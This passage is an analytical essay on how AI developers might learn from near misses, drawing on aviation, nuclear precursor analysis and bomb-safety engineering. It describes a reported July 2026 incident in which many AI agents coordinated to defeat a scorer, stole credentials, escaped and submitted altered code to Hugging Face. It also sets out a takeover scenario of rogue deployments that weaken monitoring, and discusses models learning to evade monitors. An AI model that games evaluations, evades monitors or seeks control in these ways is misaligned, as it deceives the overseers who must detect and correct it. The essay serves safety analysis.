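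In November, officials on the task force asked government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News that relayed Bloomberg's reporting. CNA reported that the protection discussed at the same day's meeting was for operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear how much AI developers would benefit.

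Protection for those who report their mistakes can easily become too broad. The FAA waives penalties for a pilot's honest mistake, but an injured passenger can still sue. A similar rule for AI could reduce regulators' penalties for a company that reports promptly, but still let victims claim damages and give no protection to anyone who hid evidence.

The reporting scheme would also need a condition on monitoring, which aviation hardly requires. A pilot usually knows when he has flown too low, but an AI company may not know what its agents have done unless it monitors them. If the duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, companies that monitor their agents badly will have less to report than those that monitor them well. Lawmakers could correct this by reserving the leniency for companies whose monitoring meets a set standard, and by treating a long delay in noticing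 an incident as a separate failure.

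## Learning from near misses when a catastrophe cannot be repeated

Investigating an accident can help prevent similar ones, but it comes too late for the people in the first. Commercial aviation could learn this way because no crash stopped the rest of the industry from flying. Commercial jets have had 645 fatal accidents since 1959, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to study it, or nobody with the power to act on the findings.

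Suppose that AI developers needed as many serious accidents as aviation has had before their systems became as safe, and that one such accident in a thousand allowed no recovery. The chance of getting through all 645 would be

0.999^645 ≈ 0.52, or 52 percent

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody knows the real proportion. The objection is strongest for extinction and a lasting loss of control. A disaster that killed a million people and left governments working would also be an AI catastrophe, but people could still investigate it.

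### What made flying safer

Airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). For jets alone, Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60 percent from one decade to the next, while the number of flights rose 22 percent.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from investigations. After the TWA crash in Virginia in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. This safeguard depended on the technology, the regulation, and the crash that persuaded the FAA to act. Without any one of them, most of the benefit would have come later or not at all, so it makes little sense to divide the credit among them.

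Manufacturers tend to emphasise technology. Airbus' *Accident Rates* says that flight envelope protection, in which computers stop pilots from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, has helped cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91 percent compared with the previous generation of jets. Airbus sells aircraft with this feature, and newer jets also differ in other ways, but a drop that large is unlikely to be a coincidence.

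According to IATA, countries completed only 63 percent of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19 percent, and its airlines had the highest accident rate. But completing reports does not by itself make a region safe. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, had the highest completion rate, 81 percent, yet its airlines had about 12 times as many accidents per flight as North Asia's, where the completion rate was 67 percent. Comparing regions also cannot measure what investigations have contributed worldwide, because airlines everywhere can use a good report.

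The safety record also leaves out the crashes most relevant to a misaligned agent. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) excludes sabotage, terrorism and suicide, so it omits the Germanwings crash. Its falling accident rates show how well the industry has prevented crashes when no one is trying to get around its safeguards.

### Heinrich's ratio

A field that cannot tolerate large accidents might learn from small ones. Heinrich, who pictured accidents as falling dominoes, also made the classic argument for this. He claimed that if the same person has 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 will cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Many safety managers concluded from this 1–29–300 ratio that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

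Critics object that small and large accidents often have different causes. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled with fuel. BP had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. But that rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar mishaps, and the precautions that prevent those do not stop a tower from overfilling.

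Boeing's figures don't show a fixed ratio either. Since 1959, there have been 2.4 nonfatal accidents for every fatal one, but in the last ten years there were 8.9. IATA lists tail strikes and landing gear problems among the most common accidents of 2025, whereas loss of control in flight, a leading cause of deaths, caused no accidents that year. An airline could eliminate tail strikes without making loss of control any less likely. Different causes may not fully explain the change in the ratio, because stronger seats and faster evacuations can prevent deaths in an accident without changing its cause.

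People who count AI incidents could easily repeat BP's mistake. A chatbot that invents a court case and an agent that evades its monitor both count as AI failures, but we would learn very little about evasion from a thousand invented court cases. Heinrich limited his claim to accidents "of the same kind", but many managers drew a broader lesson from it.

### Measuring how close an event came

Nuclear regulators have a better method, called *precursor analysis*, which estimates how far an event went towards a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used it since 1979. An analyst takes the plant's event tree, marks the defences that failed as certain to fail, and works out the chance that the others would have failed too:

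P(disaster, given the event) = P(remaining defences fail, given the failures so far)

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure. The NRC put the added risk of core damage over the previous year at about 6 in 1,000.

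Analysts can combine such results to estimate the rate of a disaster that has never happened. If ten independent events occur in a year, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. The estimate depends on the event tree being complete, because it leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has drawn.

The agents in the Hugging Face break-in could have caused a lasting loss of control only if they had also pursued a goal that required it, obtained a copy of a model, and found computers that nobody would switch off. Researchers can test how well defences protect a model and how quickly staff could shut down outside copies. They have no comparable way to measure how likely the agents were to adopt such a goal, and any estimate of the probability of a lasting loss of control would be proportional to that likelihood.

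### One event, two conclusions

Every near miss contains both a failure and a success, so people can read it as proof that the defences hold or that they are close to failing. Suppose that a system has four independent layers of defence, and that each fails 10 percent of the time at careful companies and 50 percent of the time at careless ones. The chance that the first three fail and the fourth holds is

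- at a careful company, 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009
- at a careless company, 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.0625

This near miss is about 69 times as likely at the careless company as at the careful one. But a manager who considers only the last layer will compare its chances of holding, 0.9 at the careful company and 0.5 at the careless one, and take the near miss as a sign that the company is careful.

Real cases are harder to interpret. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of data on aircraft moving around four American airports. In Atlanta, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times, but none collided. This could mean that Atlanta was heading for an accident, or that its crews and controllers were especially good at working in tight spaces. (Georgetown also reports that such cases were 31 percent more common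 in Atlanta than in Minneapolis, but by its own counts they were about 11 percent less common per encounter.) An investigator could make progress by finding out whether each collision was avoided by a defence, such as a pilot braking, or by luck.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

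In further experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when this might damage its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure, which could have been a reasonable inference from a record of survival. If the feeling rather than the estimate changed their choices, giving managers more accurate probabilities may not change what they do.

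Expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that near-miss information made people less likely to buy flood insurance, including people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

Airlines sometimes do better than the participants in these experiments. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents without a clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's account, airlines learned from a near miss if it fitted a recognised category that they knew had caused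 accidents before.

That second condition makes it harder to learn from AI near misses. No AI catastrophe has happened, so no type of near miss has ever led to one. AI companies would have to learn from the same kind of event that the airlines ignored.

The way a near miss is described can help people learn from it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. A report on the Hugging Face break-in could accurately say either that the agents' altered code never reached the company's live software or that the agents had submitted it for inclusion. The second description is more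 likely to make readers act, but it also makes exaggeration easy, so a report should explain which defences remained and how reliable they were.

### Was the Hugging Face attack the last warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, argued in August 2026 that the attack was a major warning and might be the last. Six months earlier, in the typical documented case of cheating, a single agent edited a test or looked at an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to defeat a scorer, and some were willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the group. Compared with those earlier cases, the attack felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

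Cotra expects another jump of this size to give agents a strong motive to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to do this within six months. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research, while governments and armies come to depend on the same systems. Agents that try to deceive people instead of an automated scorer might leave much less evidence, and she worries that companies could cover up such problems.

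Cotra's "more than halfway" is a judgement about distance, not a probability. The second half could be far harder than the first, because it requires agents to seek power over a long period instead of seeking a passing score. Cotra is also extrapolating from only two points.

The strongest reply is that clumsy failures should come before a successful lasting escape, because the first systems to attempt one will probably include some that overestimate their abilities. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says that little about the July hack was new, which suggests that warnings arrive in a series.

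But a failed attempt is a warning only if somebody notices it. The calculation is the same as for an agent that keeps trying to get past a single layer until a failed attempt exposes it. If one attempt in ten succeeds and staff notice half of the failures, the chance that an attempt succeeds before they notice any failure is 18 percent. If they notice one failure in 20, it is 69 percent. OpenAI took nine days to discover the attack on Hugging Face, so its monitoring in July was probably closer to the second case. Whether July's warning was the last therefore depends partly on how well companies watch their agents from now on. Patel's interview with Cotra has a section titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get", which is a weaker claim than saying July's warning was the last, and easier to defend.

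Even frequent warnings may not resemble the catastrophe. The agents in the July attack did some of what a takeover would require, such as escaping, coordinating and stealing credentials, but they had a different aim. Politicians who see the attack only as hacking may pay for better computer security and do nothing about loss of control. A slow, accumulative disaster of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would look nothing like the July attack.

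People may also recognise a warning and fail to act. *AI #179 Part 2* notes that the attack drew few questions when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Congress. But Platformer reported that accounts of the attack, including Cotra's, had started a new debate about whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development. This debate, OpenAI's new procedures and the voluntary federal practices add up to a larger response than most near misses get, though much of it depends on the companies continuing to cooperate.

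### Preparing for an accident that has never happened

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, said in 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion (quoted in Drollette). By 1968, the US government required that a bomb involved in an accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion.

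Engineers could not crash a million bombers to check the safety of the bombs they carried. Instead, they built in a "weak link", a part that the bomb needs to explode and that fails in a fire before the heat can defeat the other safety devices. Engineers can heat this part in a laboratory and measure when it fails, so they rely on known physics and component tests instead of accident data.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study also used component data, such as how often valves and pumps fail. It found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak. The study had identified this kind of danger without an accident to learn from, but its finding did not prevent the one at Three Mile Island.

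AI companies could collect similar data by planting harmful actions and counting how many their monitors miss, or by holding unannounced shutdown drills. But a model may behave differently in a drill than in an emergency, so the companies have no counterpart to the weak link, whose behaviour in a fire follows from its materials.

Other attempts to replace accident data borrow numbers from other fields. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* takes a rough ratio of 100 close calls to one real event and applies it to nuclear war. It concludes that war was very likely and that we were surprisingly lucky to avoid it. Borrowing the ratio repeats the mistake of treating Heinrich's ratio as a constant. The result also depends on the definition of a close call, because a historian who uses a looser one will find more close calls.

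Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compares advanced AI with several groups of past events, including the arrival of newly intelligent species, product defects and earlier inventions that seemed threatening. Depending on how one combines them, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Part of this spread comes from deciding what to count. For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that, after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, gives the next one a chance of

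0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimated risk is about 6 percent if an analyst sorts history into seven broad threats, and 0.6 percent if the analyst sorts it into 81 separate inventions. Freitas-Groff offers these figures only as a starting point. They are a reason to take the risk seriously, but a company cannot use them to decide which of its defences to repair.

### When small incidents could prevent the largest one

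A repair after a small incident helps prevent a catastrophe only if it blocks a route that the catastrophe would also need. After the July break-in, OpenAI could have corrected the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, which would probably have prevented a repeat of that attack. But it would not have stopped agents with another reason to escape. Removing the shared login and isolating the package service would hinder agents whatever their goal.

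The repair must also remove the problem instead of hiding it. If developers train a model until it stops triggering a monitor, the model may have learned to behave better or only to avoid detection. They can check with a second monitor that they never use in training. If the first monitor stops flagging the behaviour while the second still detects it, training has made the model harder to monitor.

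Finally, the lesson has to arrive in time:

time to notice + time to investigate + time to repair < time until a similar failure could be irreversible

OpenAI took 69 days from the agents' first note on 12 May to discover that they had attacked Hugging Face. The NTSB spent a year on the Potomac collision, twice as long as Cotra's six months. Interim measures can help, as when the FAA closed part of the helicopter route within weeks. A developer can also give itself more time, at least for its own systems, by delaying its next model. Regulators did much the same when they grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had corrected MCAS. An AI company could recreate its latest serious incident with the new model and the repaired defences, and give that model wider access only if the defences held.
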